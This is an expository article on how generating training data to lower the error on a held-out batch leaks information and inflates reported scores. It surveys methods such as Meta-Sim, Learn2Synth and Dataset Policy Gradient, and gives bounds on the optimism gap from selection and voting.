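# Test-set leakage when training data are generated to lower the error on a held-out batch

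## Held-out data, selection and leakage

Test-set leakage occurs when information about the examples used to score a machine-learning model influences how the model is made, so that the score overstates how well the model will do on new examples. The most obvious case is training a model on the test examples themselves. Artificial training data allow a less obvious kind of leakage. A program can generate an endless variety of training examples, so somebody has to decide which ones to keep, and a natural way to decide is to train a model on them and check its accuracy on a batch of real examples. Although the model never trains on that batch, the batch has influenced the choice of training data, so accuracy on it is no longer a fair measure.

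### Training, validation and test data

A supervised model learns from labelled examples, such as scans with a doctor's diagnosis attached. Its builders want it to do well on future examples, which have no labels yet, so they hold back some of the labelled ones and score the model on those. Scores on the training examples are a poor guide to performance on new ones. The University of Edinburgh course notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* explpain that a straight-line fit never does worse on its training data than a constant, even when the data are pure noise, because a line with zero slope is a constant.

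Standard practice splits the examples three ways. Training data are used to set the model's parameters, the numbers it uses to make predictions. Validation data (or development data) are for comparing variants of the model, such as one with more layers or a longer training run. Test data are only for reporting the error of the final choice. The University of Cambridge's *Dataset splitting*, a student handout, recommends using the test data only once if possible. It also adds a phase that the textbook split leaves out, the actual use of the system, when nobody has true labels to check its predictions against. The purpose of splitting the data is to predict performance in that phase.

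The quantity to estimate is the population error: the expected error on a new example from the distribution of interest. Write f for the model, x for an input, y for its true label and L(y, f(x)) for the loss, which in a classification task is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Then

population error = E[L(y, f(x))],

where the expectation runs over all the examples (x, y) that the distribution could yield. Nobody has the whole distribution, so builders take the average loss over M held-out examples instead. If those examples really come from the distribution, the loss on each has the population error as its expected value, and so does the average. The estimate is then unbiased: too high on some draws, too low on others, right on average. The University of Edinburgh notes treat that "if" as a big assumption and usually a false one, since the world changes. That is a separate trouble,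 and leakage can ruin a score even where the assumption holds.

The argument also assumes that f stays fixed while the examples vary. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that a held-out score is a valid estimate because the model is independent of the held-out examples. Without independence, the expected loss on a held-out example need not equal the population error. In the extreme case, a lookup table of the held-out answers has zero held-out error but can't predict anything else. Independence also fails, though less severely, when the builders look at a held-out score and change which model they keep.

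### The error bar on an honest score

An unbiased score can still miss. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions, and works out how far the score on one draw tends to stray from the true mean. For right-or-wrong questions, the standard error of an accuracy p on n questions is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

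With n = 500 and p = 0.8, the standard error is √(0.16/500), about 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from roughly 76.5% to 83.5%. Halving the standard error would take 2,000 examples, because it shrinks with the square root of n.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent and that there are enough of them. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that a standard error which allowed for the grouping was three times as large as the naive one. On small tests, a model can answer every question correctly and get a standard error of zero, even though its true accuracy may be below 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that, in simulations with fewer than a few hundred questions, intervals of this type contain the true value far less often than they should.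 It recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. The simple formula is adequate for 500 independent examples and an accuracy near 80%.

An error of 1.8 points does limited harm when it is as likely to lower a score as to raise it. Selection favors errors that raise the score, even if no real example enters the training data.

### Leakage by copying

Leakage has no settled definition. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) notes this and informally defines it as training a model on information that should not be available during training. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define it as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and its target that results from how researchers collected, sampled or pre-processed the data. Their eight types range from having no test set to testing on patients who also appear in the training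 data, and their survey found 294 affected papers across 17 scientific fields. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the widest definition, in which leakage means that information intended only for deployment becomes accessible during development. This definition suits generated training data best, because such data can pass on information about the held-out batch even when no individual row looks like a leak.

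That flow can take two routes. In copying, test items enter the training data, word for word or in paraphrase. In selection, no item enters, but the score on the items influences what a model trains on. Everything that follows is about selection, but copying still needs some attention, partly because it is the route people usually check for and partly because generated data can also contain copies.

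In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates" of test items. These are training items that differ from a test item in wording but match it in substance, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. The search covered all of the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems in a CodeForces set of competition programming tasks. Standard filters look mostly for shared strings of text, and the most effective single filter removed 6.5% of the duplicates. The researchers also found about half of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, word for word in the training data, an error that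 the Olmo team has since fixed.

Spiesberger and colleagues tested how such duplicates affect scores by training Olmo 3 further on rewritten versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by about as much on the other half, although none of the items in the other half had a duplicate in the added data. Texts that were only close to MuSR items in topic produced almost no gain. With duplicates at the rate the researchers estimate for natural training data, about 4 items in 10,000, accuracy on held-out items still rose by 10 to 11 points.

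Training data can still point towards the test answers after the exact questions have been deleted. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists synthetic data, paraphrases and samples distilled from other models among the material that can do this. A team that generates training data with a language model therefore has to consider whether that model was itself trained on the test. Teams can search the training data for copied questions, but selection leaves no copy to find.

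### Leakage by selection

Suppose a team has 500 labelled real examples and a program, the generator, that produces artificial ones. The team generates 100 artificial datasets, each with different generator settings, and trains a model, the learner, on each. It then scores all 100 models on the same 500 real examples and publishes the best score. Those 500 examples are the selection batch, because the team uses the error on them to choose which generated data to keep. The term "test set" is best reserved for real examples that have influenced no choice, so this team has no test set.

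The team has broken no rule that most practitioners would recognise. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* summarises half of the usual convention as "Anything goes on the training set"; the other half is that models compete on the test set. No learner trained on a real example, and a search of the 100 datasets for copies would find nothing.

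The team also had a good reason to score on real data. *Synthetic Data, Real Errors* (van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar, 2023) gives an example in which classifiers were trained on artificial versions of a prostate-cancer dataset, made with generators of different depths. On held-out artificial records, accuracy was much higher for the deeper generator and vastly overestimated accuracy on real patients. On real held-out records, the classifiers did about equally well. Artificial data should therefore be evaluated on real examples, but these are often scarce, which is one reason for generating data at all. A team with 500 real examples will be tempted to use the same 500 for everything.

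Now suppose that all 100 datasets are equally good and every learner has a true accuracy of 80%. Each score, taken alone, is an unbiased estimate of 80% with a standard error of 1.8 points. The team does not publish a score taken alone, though. It publishes the highest of 100 noisy scores, which would typically land some points above 80%. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, gives the general statement for gains over a baseline model, and it holds equally for plain scores. Writing s(c) for the score of candidate c,

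E[max s(c)] ≥ max E[s(c)].

The left side is the score the team publishes, averaged over possible selection batches. The right side is the true accuracy of the best candidate in the pool, which the winner's true accuracy cannot exceed. The optimism gap is the winner's score on the selection batch minus its accuracy on new examples.

If the datasets differ in quality, the winner is probably better than a typical candidate, so picking it is sensible. The inequality casts doubt only on the published number. A team with another 500 untouched examples could make the same choice, score the winner once on those examples, and report an unbiased figure.

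The model the team ends up with depends on the 500 real examples, even though the winning training run would have gone exactly the same way without them. This is because a different 500 might have led the team to choose a different dataset. A choice among 100 candidates can carry at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, of information about the batch, which is very little compared with 500 labels but enough to bias the score.

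Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured the effects of both duplication and selection on a corpus of 2,047 tabular datasets. When copies of evaluation rows made up 10% of the data, score inflation depended on the learner's capacity to memorise single rows. The standardized effect, meaning the average inflation divided by its spread across datasets, was 0.37 for naive Bayes, a very simple classifier, and 1.11 for decision trees. Inflation from selection depended more on the amount of data. Picking the best-scoring of several random seeds inflated scores on small datasets, but the effect had vanished by 5,000 rows, as expected if it came from sampling noise. However, Roth selected among model configurations and seeds, not training sets, so the selection result applies to generated data only by analogy.

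### Adaptive choice

The team in the story could have written down all 100 generator settings before looking at any score. Dwork and colleagues point out that a standard correction for multiple comparisons is enough if the full list of candidates is known and independent of the held-out data. But most teams would more likely generate ten datasets, look at the scores, move the generator's settings towards those of the best, and generate ten more. A query is any use of the selection batch that returns an answer, and a choice is adaptive when it depends on earlier answers from the same data.

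Dwork and colleagues describe an analysis as a sequence of procedures, each of which receives the dataset and the outputs of the procedures before it. Every procedure may be perfectly reliable when those earlier outputs are fixed values and the dataset is fresh. In an adaptive analysis the earlier outputs came from the same dataset, so the dataset is no longer fresh by the second step, and the argument for unbiasedness fails there. Adaptivity also increases the number of models to guard against. Under a fixed plan there is exactly one eleventh model, but if the choice of the eleventh depends on ten yes-or-no answers, there are up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possibilities. In the worst case, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), held-out data can lose their guarantees rather quickly.

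Researchers can select on test data without acting in bad faith. The University of Cambridge handout describes a researcher whose new method scores 64% on 100 test items, while an existing method scores 68%. The researcher changes a setting and gets 62%, keeps trying, reaches 77% after eight experiments, then stops and reports that score. Yet both methods might have a true accuracy of 70%, with both reliably answering 40% of items correctly and guessing the rest with a 50% chance of being right. Each new setting might only change the guesses. If the methods reliably answer exactly 40 of the 100 test items, at least one of eight such runs will reach 77% about one time in three.

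Something similar happens on Kaggle, a site for prediction contests that shows a public ranking on one test set and decides the final ranking on another. According to the University of Edinburgh notes, Greg Park, a competitor who knew about overfitting, reached second place in the public ranking but finished below one of the available baselines in the final one.

Queries also differ in how much information they reveal about the held-out data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* suggests a hidden server that shows only the ranking of submissions, so that developers learn less from each evaluation. Accuracy on 500 examples can take 501 values, so reporting it reveals at most about nine bits. Some methods of generating data get much more information from each query, because they receive a derivative that indicates how to change the generated data to lower the error on the batch.

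So the team's published number is too high on average, but the inequality alone does not show whether the excess is negligible or accounts for most of the reported progress. The excess must depend on the size of the selection batch, the number of queries, what each query returns and whether later choices respond to earlier answers. It should also depend on how similar the candidates are, because learners trained on similar data tend to get the same examples wrong, so 100 of them amount to far fewer than 100 independent draws. The direct way to measure the excess is to score the winner again on real examples that played no part in choosing it.

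## How training data are generated to lower a held-out error

The team with 500 real examples picked one dataset out of 100. Researchers have automated this kind of choice with programs that change the generator after each check against real examples. How much information from the selection batch can end up in the generated data depends largely on whether each check returns a single score, a derivative, or a separate reward for every generated text.

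### The nested objective

Write D for a generated dataset, A(D) for the learner after it has trained on D, and L_sel for the average loss on the selection batch. A generator with settings θ produces D partly at random, so the goal is to find the θ that minimises

E[L_sel(A(D))],

where the expectation runs over the datasets that the generator could produce. One optimisation sits inside another. The inner loop computes A(D) by ordinary training on generated data, and the outer loop changes θ to bring L_sel down.

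No real example enters the inner loop. Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Learn2Synth* that their network for labelling brain scans avoids a bias towards the real scans because it never trains on them. But the learner's final weights still depend on the selection batch through θ and D.

L_sel stands in for the population error, and the outer loop searches for learners that make it low. Some of these learners will do well on new examples, but others will have a low L_sel because of chance features of the batch, such as a few wrong labels or an unusual mix of cases, and the objective doesn't distinguish between the two kinds.

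The objective is also hard to optimize in practice, because evaluating it once takes a whole training run, and an image generator often includes a graphics engine that has no usable derivative. Most of the ingenuity in these methods goes into finding out how to change the generated data despite this, without using too much computation.

### One score for a whole dataset

The simplest approach is to try some settings of θ, generate data, train the learner, read the score, and adjust the settings, treating everything between θ and the score as a black box. In *Learning to Generate 3D Training Data through Hybrid Gradient*, Yang and Deng (2019) describe an earlier system of their own that did this by artificial evolution. It mutated and combined cubes, spheres and other simple shapes, and scored the results by how well a network trained on them performed. An AI agent that reads a score and then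 rewrites the training data follows the same pattern.

*Meta-Sim* (Kar, Prakash and colleagues, 2019) uses reinforcement learning to generate training images for detecting cars in KITTI, a collection of street scenes photographed from a car in and around Karlsruhe. A set of probabilistic rules first lays out a road with cars, buildings and trees. A neural network then shifts the positions and angles of the objects, and a game engine renders the picture. Nobody has to label the images by hand, because the engine already has the location of every car.

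The system pursued two goals in turn. It first made the rendered images statistically similar to real photographs, which needs no labels. It then worked on the nested objective, with 100 labelled KITTI images as the selection batch. Since the score has no derivative with respect to θ, Kar and colleagues used REINFORCE, a standard method for learning from a bare score. The network outputs an average value for each attribute, such as a car's position, and the system draws the actual value at random from around that average. Let S be the scenes drawn in one round, p_θ(S) their probability under the current settings, and b a moving average of recent scores. After training the learner on S and scoring it, the system moves θ in the direction

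(score(S) − b) · ∇_θ log p_θ(S).

Scenes like S become more probable when the score is above the recent average and less probable when it is below. These steps raise the expected score when averaged over many rounds, but each step is very noisy because all the scenes in a round share one score. A round in the driving experiment had 256 scenes, so a good score reinforced all 256 arrangements, including any that had done harm.

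This stage lasted eight rounds, so it used only eight scores from the selection batch. (Kar and colleagues had also used the 100 images to decide when to stop the earlier, label-free stage.) The gain on separate KITTI images was small. Average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, rose from 65.9 to 66.7 on the easy cases, stayed at 66.3 on the moderate ones and rose from 66.0 to 66.2 on the hard ones. Most of the improvement over the original rules, which had scored between 62.2 and 63.7, came from matching the unlabelled photographs. With so few scores, all of them noisy, the batch can't have shaped the generated data very much.

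### A derivative taken through training

Training by gradient descent is a chain of differentiable steps, so one can calculate how the final loss on the selection batch would change if a training example changed slightly. This derivative is called the hypergradient.

In a toy example, the model is a single number w, which is its prediction for everything. It starts at 0 and takes one gradient step, with learning rate 0.5, on a single generated number x with loss ½(w − x)². After the step, w = x/2. The held-out batch is the single number 3, with loss ½(w − 3)². If x is 2, then w is 1 and the held-out loss is 2. The derivative of that loss with respect to x is (w − 3) · ½ = −1, so increasing x lowers the loss. Raising x until the loss reaches its minimum gives x = 6, w = 3 and a loss of zero. The model then predicts the held-out value exactly, although it trained only on the number 6.

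For a real network and one training step, w′ = w − η∇_w ℓ(w, x), where η is the learning rate and ℓ the training loss, the chain rule gives

∂L_sel/∂x = −η · ∇L_sel(w′) · ∂²ℓ/∂w∂x.

The last factor is how the training gradient changes with x. When training takes many steps, the program works backwards from the final weights. At each step it collects a contribution for the data used there, then passes the remaining derivative back to the weights before that step.

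In 2015, Maclaurin and colleagues used hypergradients to learn the individual pixels of training images. According to *Generative Teaching Networks* (Such, Rawal and colleagues, 2019), Maclaurin's group produced ten images such that a network trained on them would do as well as possible on the validation set of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Later work raised the number to 100. Such and colleagues found it hard to go much further by adjusting separate images, so they instead adjusted a neural network, the generator, that produces images from random noise and a label such as "7". The inner loop trains a learner on these images for a fixed number of steps. The outer loop measures the learner's loss on real images and sends the derivative back through the whole training run to the generator.

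Each round of Generative Teaching Networks is a cold start, with a new learner that has random weights and an architecture drawn from a predefined set. This prevents the generated data from relying on the quirks of one learner. The purpose was to speed up training so that large numbers of network designs could be compared quickly, and the generated images trained a network about nine times as fast as real ones.

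Yang and Deng render training images with a graphics engine, so their "hybrid gradient" has two parts. They compute the exact hypergradient of the selection-batch loss with respect to the rendered images. They estimate the derivative of the images with respect to the generator's settings by changing the settings slightly in random directions, rendering each scene again with the same random seed, and comparing the images. Multiplying the two parts gives an update for the settings. This takes far fewer training runs than black-box search, which trains a network for every set of settings it tries. The learner starts each round with its weights from the previous round (a warm start).

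Learn2Synth differentiates through only one training step, the fewest possible. It alternates between a synthetic pass and a real pass. In the synthetic pass, a segmentation network, which labels the tissue at each point of a scan, takes one training step on artificial brain scans. In the real pass, the updated network labels a real scan, and Learn2Synth backpropagates the loss through that training step to the part of the generator that adds noise and other artefacts. One factor in the resulting derivative is the gradient of the real-scan loss with respect to the segmentation network's weights. Hu and colleagues point out that ordinary training on real data would use this gradient to update the network directly. Learn2Synth uses it to update the generator, whose scans then train the network.

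### A reward for each generated text

Text is harder to optimise than images because words can't be changed by small amounts. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem, but if each dataset receives only one score, every reward requires its own training run. In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) estimate that this could take thousands of times as much computation as ordinary reinforcement learning for language models. Their method, Dataset Policy Gradient, extracts a separate reward for each text from a single training run.

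The trick is to give each generated text xᵢ a weight wᵢ that multiplies its loss during training. All the weights equal 1, so they have no effect on the training. They do provide something to differentiate. Let Φ be the quantity to maximise, for instance the negative of the selection-batch loss. The reward for text i is

τᵢ = ∂Φ/∂wᵢ, evaluated with all weights at 1.

A large positive τᵢ means that a little more emphasis on this text would have made the trained learner better on the selection batch.

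In each round of the algorithm, the program draws a set of prompts, which in the experiments were Wikipedia articles to paraphrase. The generator, a language model, writes several versions for each prompt, typically four. The program then trains the learner on all the texts, pooled into one training set or optionally divided into several. It measures Φ and computes every τᵢ by going backwards through training. Next, it compares the reward of each version with those of the other versions for the same prompt, and adjusts the generator to make the better ones more likely. This comparison within groups is the core of GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method. Finally, the program resets the learner to its original weights and begins the next round with new prompts.

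Why should a derivative with respect to a weight be the right reward for the generator? Suppose the generator becomes slightly more likely to write xᵢ. On average, the learner will see xᵢ slightly more often, which has almost the same effect as leaving the data alone and raising wᵢ. Thrush and colleagues make this precise by setting wᵢ to the ratio of the text's new probability to its old one. Differentiating then gives the update

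Σᵢ τᵢ · ∇_θ log π_θ(xᵢ),

where π_θ(xᵢ) is the probability that the generator writes xᵢ. They prove that the expected value of this update differs from the true gradient of the nested objective by at most the order of

η^(1/4) · B^(−1/2) + √(ηT)

for a learner that takes T steps with batch size B. The error arises because reweighting a text preserves the average training gradient but changes its variance. Small learning rates and large batches keep it low.

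The theorem assumes plain gradient descent and a smooth, convex loss, and language-model training meets neither condition in practice. In the experiments, the method worked when the learner trained with Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, and mostly failed with plain gradient descent. The theorem also concerns only the objective the user supplies. If Φ measures performance on a selection batch, a small approximation error means that the generator closely follows that batch, including its chance features, but implies nothing about the population error.

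With a single step of plain gradient descent, the reward has a simple form:

τᵢ = η · ∇L_sel · ∇ℓ(xᵢ).

The reward for a generated text xᵢ is large when training on xᵢ would push the weights in the same direction as training on the selection batch. In effect, the generator is rewarded for texts that can substitute for the batch as training data.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) build on this idea in *OPTIMSYN*. One language model reads a source document and writes a rubric, a set of instructions for a good exercise. A larger model follows the rubric to produce a question and answer. The system then scores the pair by how closely the training step it would cause lines up with the gradient on real validation questions, using a learner that has already had a short warm-up. This takes less compute because it doesn't require a new training run for each batch of pairs. A pair that fails basic checks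 on format and safety receives a fixed penalty, and the rubric writer learns from comparing five rubrics per document. When Fan and colleagues trained models on random subsets of the generated pairs, a subset's average alignment score explained a little over half of the variation in test accuracy.

These methods extract very different amounts of information from a selection batch. Meta-Sim's labelled stage used eight scores. In one set of experiments, Thrush and colleagues ran 120 rounds with 1,024 texts each, which gave 122,880 rewards, all computed from the same 2,320 or so real passages. The rewards within a round are not independent, so comparing these counts overstates the difference. A language model can also express far more than Meta-Sim, which can move cars around. Thrush and colleagues got a language model to write out a 32-character identifier that appeared only in the outer loop's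 loss.

### Which real data did which job

Whether any of this inflates a published result depends on which examples the researchers scored at the end.

| Work | Real data in the outer loop | Data for the reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Kar and colleagues | 100 labelled images from the KITTI training set | KITTI validation set |
| Such and colleagues | 50,000 MNIST or 45,000 CIFAR10 training images | 10,000 test images in each case |
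| Yang and Deng | Training or validation images from four datasets, including 135 face renderings and 50 object renderings | Separate test images, including 135 faces and 50 objects |
| Hu and colleagues | 29, 5 or 1 hand-labelled brain scans | 5, 29 or 33 other scans, plus scans of another type |
| Thrush and colleagues | About 2,320 passages per language from LAMBADA, a word-prediction test | About 2,320 other passages |
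| Fan and colleagues | Development questions from MMLU-Pro (history); the MedQA test split (medicine) | 12 benchmarks, including MedQA |

The first five kept the two columns apart. Yang and Deng took particular care that no person's face and no object in their renderings appeared on both sides. A purely random split could have put the same face, lit differently, in both halves. They were less strict in a side experiment, where they tried ten random generator settings, apparently ranked them by error on the test images, and used the best, median and worst as starting points for their method. This let the test images influence a choice, but it can hardly have helped, since the run from the worst start finished with an average error of 22.0 degrees and the run from the best start with 22.5.

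It is unclear whether Fan and colleagues report a score on the same questions they used to steer the generator. In the medical experiments, they steered it with the official test split of MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and MedQA accuracy rose from 51.5% to 58.8%. Their description of the benchmarks doesn't name the split behind that figure. If it was the test split, the figure is a score on the selection batch. But they report in an appendix that the validation and evaluation questions barely overlap, which could not be true if they were the same questions, so the score may come from another split. The other medical results also show no sign of a special advantage on MedQA. Accuracy rose more on two benchmarks that they didn't use to steer the generator, by 11 points on the health questions of MMLU-Pro and by nearly 15 on PubMedQA. This comparison is inconclusive, however, because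 the benchmarks differ in how much room they leave for improvement.

The name of a split does not reliably indicate its role, so readers have to check how each set of examples was used. Kar and colleagues call their selection batch "validation data" and report results on a set also called "validation". Such and colleagues use the training split for the outer loop, and Fan and colleagues use a test split.

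### The selection batch counts as training data

The toy example, the shared gradient in Learn2Synth and the one-step formula for text all support treating a selection batch as training data for the combined system of generator and learner, even if the learner is never trained on it directly. Using a batch this way is legitimate, but the error on it is a training error, and leakage occurs when someone reports it as a test error.

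Anyone with a selection batch could therefore also have trained the learner on it directly. This obvious baseline was hard to beat in three of the studies.

Kar and colleagues took the detector trained on Meta-Sim's images and trained it further on the 100 labelled photographs. Its average precision on the easy cases rose from 66.7 to 72.4. A detector trained on images from the original, untuned rules and then on the same photographs reached 71.3, so Meta-Sim's tuning added only about one point once both detectors had trained on the photographs. The photographs therefore helped far more as direct training data than as a guide for the generator. The generated images still helped, since a detector that started from general-purpose pretraining and trained only on the 100 photographs scored 61.2.

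Thrush and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Training a Llama 3.2 model on their optimised data lowered its perplexity on held-out Spanish passages from 204 to 31. Training directly on the passages used to steer the optimisation lowered it to 18. Direct training also gave lower perplexity than the optimised data in German, French and Italian.

The results on brain scans are more mixed. Hu and colleagues report Dice scores, which measure the overlap between predicted and true regions and have a maximum of 1. With 29 labelled scans, direct training scored 0.941 on new scans of the same type, and Learn2Synth scored 0.895. On one type of scan that had played no part in training or steering, direct training fell to 0.419, while Learn2Synth scored 0.804. Using generated data made the network more robust in this case, which supports the argument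 that the network avoids some of the bias of direct training.

That protection has limits. When tuned on a single labelled scan, Learn2Synth scored 0.718 on scans of the same type, while a network trained on the standard artificial scans, with no real data, scored 0.861. The tuned generator did worse, as would be expected if the outer loop had overfitted to that one scan. The problem was visible because the test scans had not been used for tuning.

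Teams can also mix the batch into the generated training data. With five labelled scans, Hu and colleagues got 0.859 from mixing, 0.863 from training on artificial scans and then real ones, and 0.871 from Learn2Synth. These figures are too close to rank, given only five test scans and a spread of about 0.02 to 0.03.

### A workable division of the data

A sound experiment needs at least three separate sets of real examples. The outer loop minimizes the error on the first, the selection batch. The second, a tuning set, is used to choose when to stop, which learning rates to use and which version of the method to keep, because the selection-batch error may keep falling after the population error has begun to rise. Such and colleagues set aside 10,000 MNIST images for tuning, and Hu and colleagues set aside five scans. The third, the test set, is used only after everything else is final.

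Related examples belong on the same side of every split, as in Yang and Deng's division of faces by person. Every baseline should have the same real data as the new method, including the tuning set, because a method that tries twenty configurations has an advantage over a baseline that tries one, and that advantage is unrelated to its generated data. The comparison should at least include direct training on the selection batch, an untuned generator, and an untuned generator combined with direct training. The last is the most likely to show that the outer loop didn't improve results enough to justify its extra computation.

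If the learner keeps its weights each time the data are regenerated (a warm start), those weights depend on every earlier version of the data, and training on the final dataset alone may not reproduce its performance. Kar and colleagues checked this by training a detector on the finished Meta-Sim data. It was about as accurate as the one trained while the data were still changing.

Dividing the data this way is hard for a team with only 500 real examples. If it uses 200 to steer the generator, 100 for tuning and 200 for the final test, the standard error at 80% accuracy grows from 1.8 to 2.8 points, and the outer loop has less than half of the data to learn from. Using all 500 for everything would be much more convenient, and acceptable if it inflated the score only slightly.

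## Mathematical results on inflated held-out scores

Whether the team can safely use all 500 examples for everything depends on what the outer loop does with the results. Picking the best of 100 datasets inflates the score by a few points. Combining the datasets that did well can inflate it much more, and if the outer loop can adjust the generated data freely, the score may be almost uninformative about performance on new examples.

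### Picking the best of many

In the earlier example of 100 datasets, the learners all have a true accuracy of 80%. Each score on the 500 examples is roughly a draw from a normal distribution with a mean of 80% and a standard error of 1.8 points. If the learners make their mistakes independently, the highest of the 100 scores is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the mean. The highest score is therefore about 84.5%, an optimism gap of about 4.5 points.

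A common approximation for k candidates and n examples is

gap ≈ σ · √(2 ln k / n),

where σ is the standard deviation of the loss on a single example, here √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. This gives 5.4 points, which is too high. For normally distributed scores the expression is really an upper limit, and as Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, point out, the true value approaches it only as the number of candidates grows. The formula does get the pattern right. The number of candidates has a weak effect, because it sits inside a logarithm: trying 1,000 datasets instead of 100 raises the gap from 4.5 points to a little under 6. A larger batch helps more. With 5,000 examples, the gap for 100 datasets is only 1.4 points.

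The example assumes that no dataset is better than any other. Suppose instead that the true accuracies vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 3 points. More of the winner's lead then comes from quality rather than luck. Its true accuracy is on average about 6.5 points above a typical candidate's, and the gap between its held-out score and its true accuracy falls to about 2.3 points.

The assumption of independent mistakes is also pessimistic. Two learners with 80% accuracy and independent mistakes are both right on 64% of examples and both wrong on 4%, so their results match on 68%. Learners trained on datasets from one generator probably match more often, say on 90% of examples. Most of the luck in their scores is then shared, because a batch that happens to be easy for one is easy for the others. Shared luck moves all 100 scores up or down together, so picking the highest score does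 not select for it. If ρ is the correlation between the losses of any two learners, the gap is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At 90% agreement, ρ is about 0.69 and the gap falls from 4.5 points to 2.5.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) prove a limit of this kind without assuming normal distributions in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. The limit is the larger of two terms, one that depends on the number of groups of similar models instead of the number of models, and one that shrinks as the models within a group agree more. They also found that real image classifiers agree with each other far more than their accuracies alone would imply.

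A team can reduce the gap further by picking at random among its top results. Russo and Zou show that picking at random among the top m₀ of m results lowers the limit from σ√(2 ln m / n) to σ√(2 ln(m/m₀) / n). If the team with 100 equally good datasets picked at random from the top ten, the gap would be about 3.1 points instead of 4.5. If the datasets differ in quality, though, the team would often pass over the best one.

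### Combining the candidates that scored well

Selecting the best classifier uses the 100 scores only to find the highest. A method that uses all of them can inflate the result much more. Suppose the labels of the 500 examples are coin flips, so every classifier has a true accuracy of 50%, and the 100 classifiers also guess at random. Each score has a standard error of √(0.25/500), or 2.2 percentage points, and the best classifier scores about 56% on the batch.

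Reversing all the answers of a classifier that scores 48% produces one that scores 52%. After the analyst reverses every classifier that scores below 50%, all 100 score at least 50% on this batch. The original scores differ from 50% by an average of √(2/π) standard errors, or about 1.8 points, so each classifier now has a probability of about 51.8% of getting any given example in the batch right.

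Now let the classifiers vote. Of the 100 votes on an example, 51.8 are right on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The chance that the majority is right is then Φ(1.8/5), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. In general,

score of the vote ≈ Φ(√(2k/(πn))).

For k = 100 and n = 500, this is Φ(0.357), or 64%. On new examples the vote is right half the time, because the reversals reflected only chance features of the batch.

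| Random classifiers scored | Best single score | Score of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 54% |
| 100 | 56% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 57% | 87% |

None of the 100 classifiers depended on an earlier score. Only the final step was adaptive, and it used one bit from each score, whether that score was above or below 50%.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a similar attack on the public rankings of prediction contests. The attacker discards the classifiers that do worse than chance instead of reversing them, and takes a majority vote of the rest. This is less efficient, and would reach about 60% in the example above. Blum and Hardt prove that the vote beats chance on the held-out labels by on the order of √(k/n). They also simulated the attack with 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public ranking. The final vote scored much better than chance on those 4,000 but stayed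 at chance on the other 8,000.

For two classes, no strategy that receives only scores can inflate the held-out score by much more than √(k/n). Mania and colleagues give a counting argument for this. A score on n examples can take only n + 1 values, so an analyst who follows fixed rules has at most (n + 1)^(k − 1) possible choices for the k-th model, one for each sequence of earlier scores. Putting that number into the formula for the best of many candidates replaces ln k with roughly k ln n, which gives √(k/n) up to a logarithmic factor.

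More classes make the attack harder. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, show that with m equally plausible labels per example, an attacker needs at least about m times as many queries for the same inflation. They also attacked a version of ImageNet, a photo benchmark, with 1,000 classes and 50,000 test images. Their best strategy started from a good existing model's two most likely labels for each image and inflated the score by about 3 points after 5,000 queries. With coin-flip labels and two classes, the voting formula gives 10 points for the same number of test images and queries. Feldman and colleagues think a well-intentioned researcher is unlikely to carry out such a sophisticated attack by accident.

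A simpler version could happen by accident when the candidates are generated datasets. In a hypothetical example, the real labels are again coin flips, and each of 100 generated datasets labels the same inputs by its own arbitrary rule. A learner trained on any one of these datasets is then a random classifier. The team keeps the 50 datasets whose learners score highest on the selection batch, pools them, and trains a final learner on the pool. The pool contains about 50 conflicting labels for each input, and a sufficiently flexible learner will predict the most common one. That prediction is the majority vote of the datasets that scored well, so the final learner would get about 60% on the selection batch and 50% on new examples.

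Real generated datasets have much more in common with each other than these do, which should weaken the effect. But keeping the data that scored well, merging them and retraining is ordinary practice, and a team that has done it can't use the formula for the best of 100 to correct its score.

### Adjusting the data freely

The candidates in the selection and voting examples existed before anyone saw a score, but an outer loop with a hypergradient can change the training data themselves. The one-weight toy model in section two reached zero held-out loss after training on one well-chosen number. Linear regression extends the example to d weights.

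A linear model predicts y as w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. Suppose it is trained on d artificial points, where the i-th point has feature i equal to 1, all other features equal to 0, and a label cᵢ that can be any number. Least-squares training on these points sets each weight wᵢ to exactly cᵢ, so choosing the labels is the same as choosing the weights. Adjusting the labels to minimise the squared error on the selection batch therefore produces an ordinary least-squares fit to that batch, even though the learner trains only on artificial points that look nothing like the real examples.

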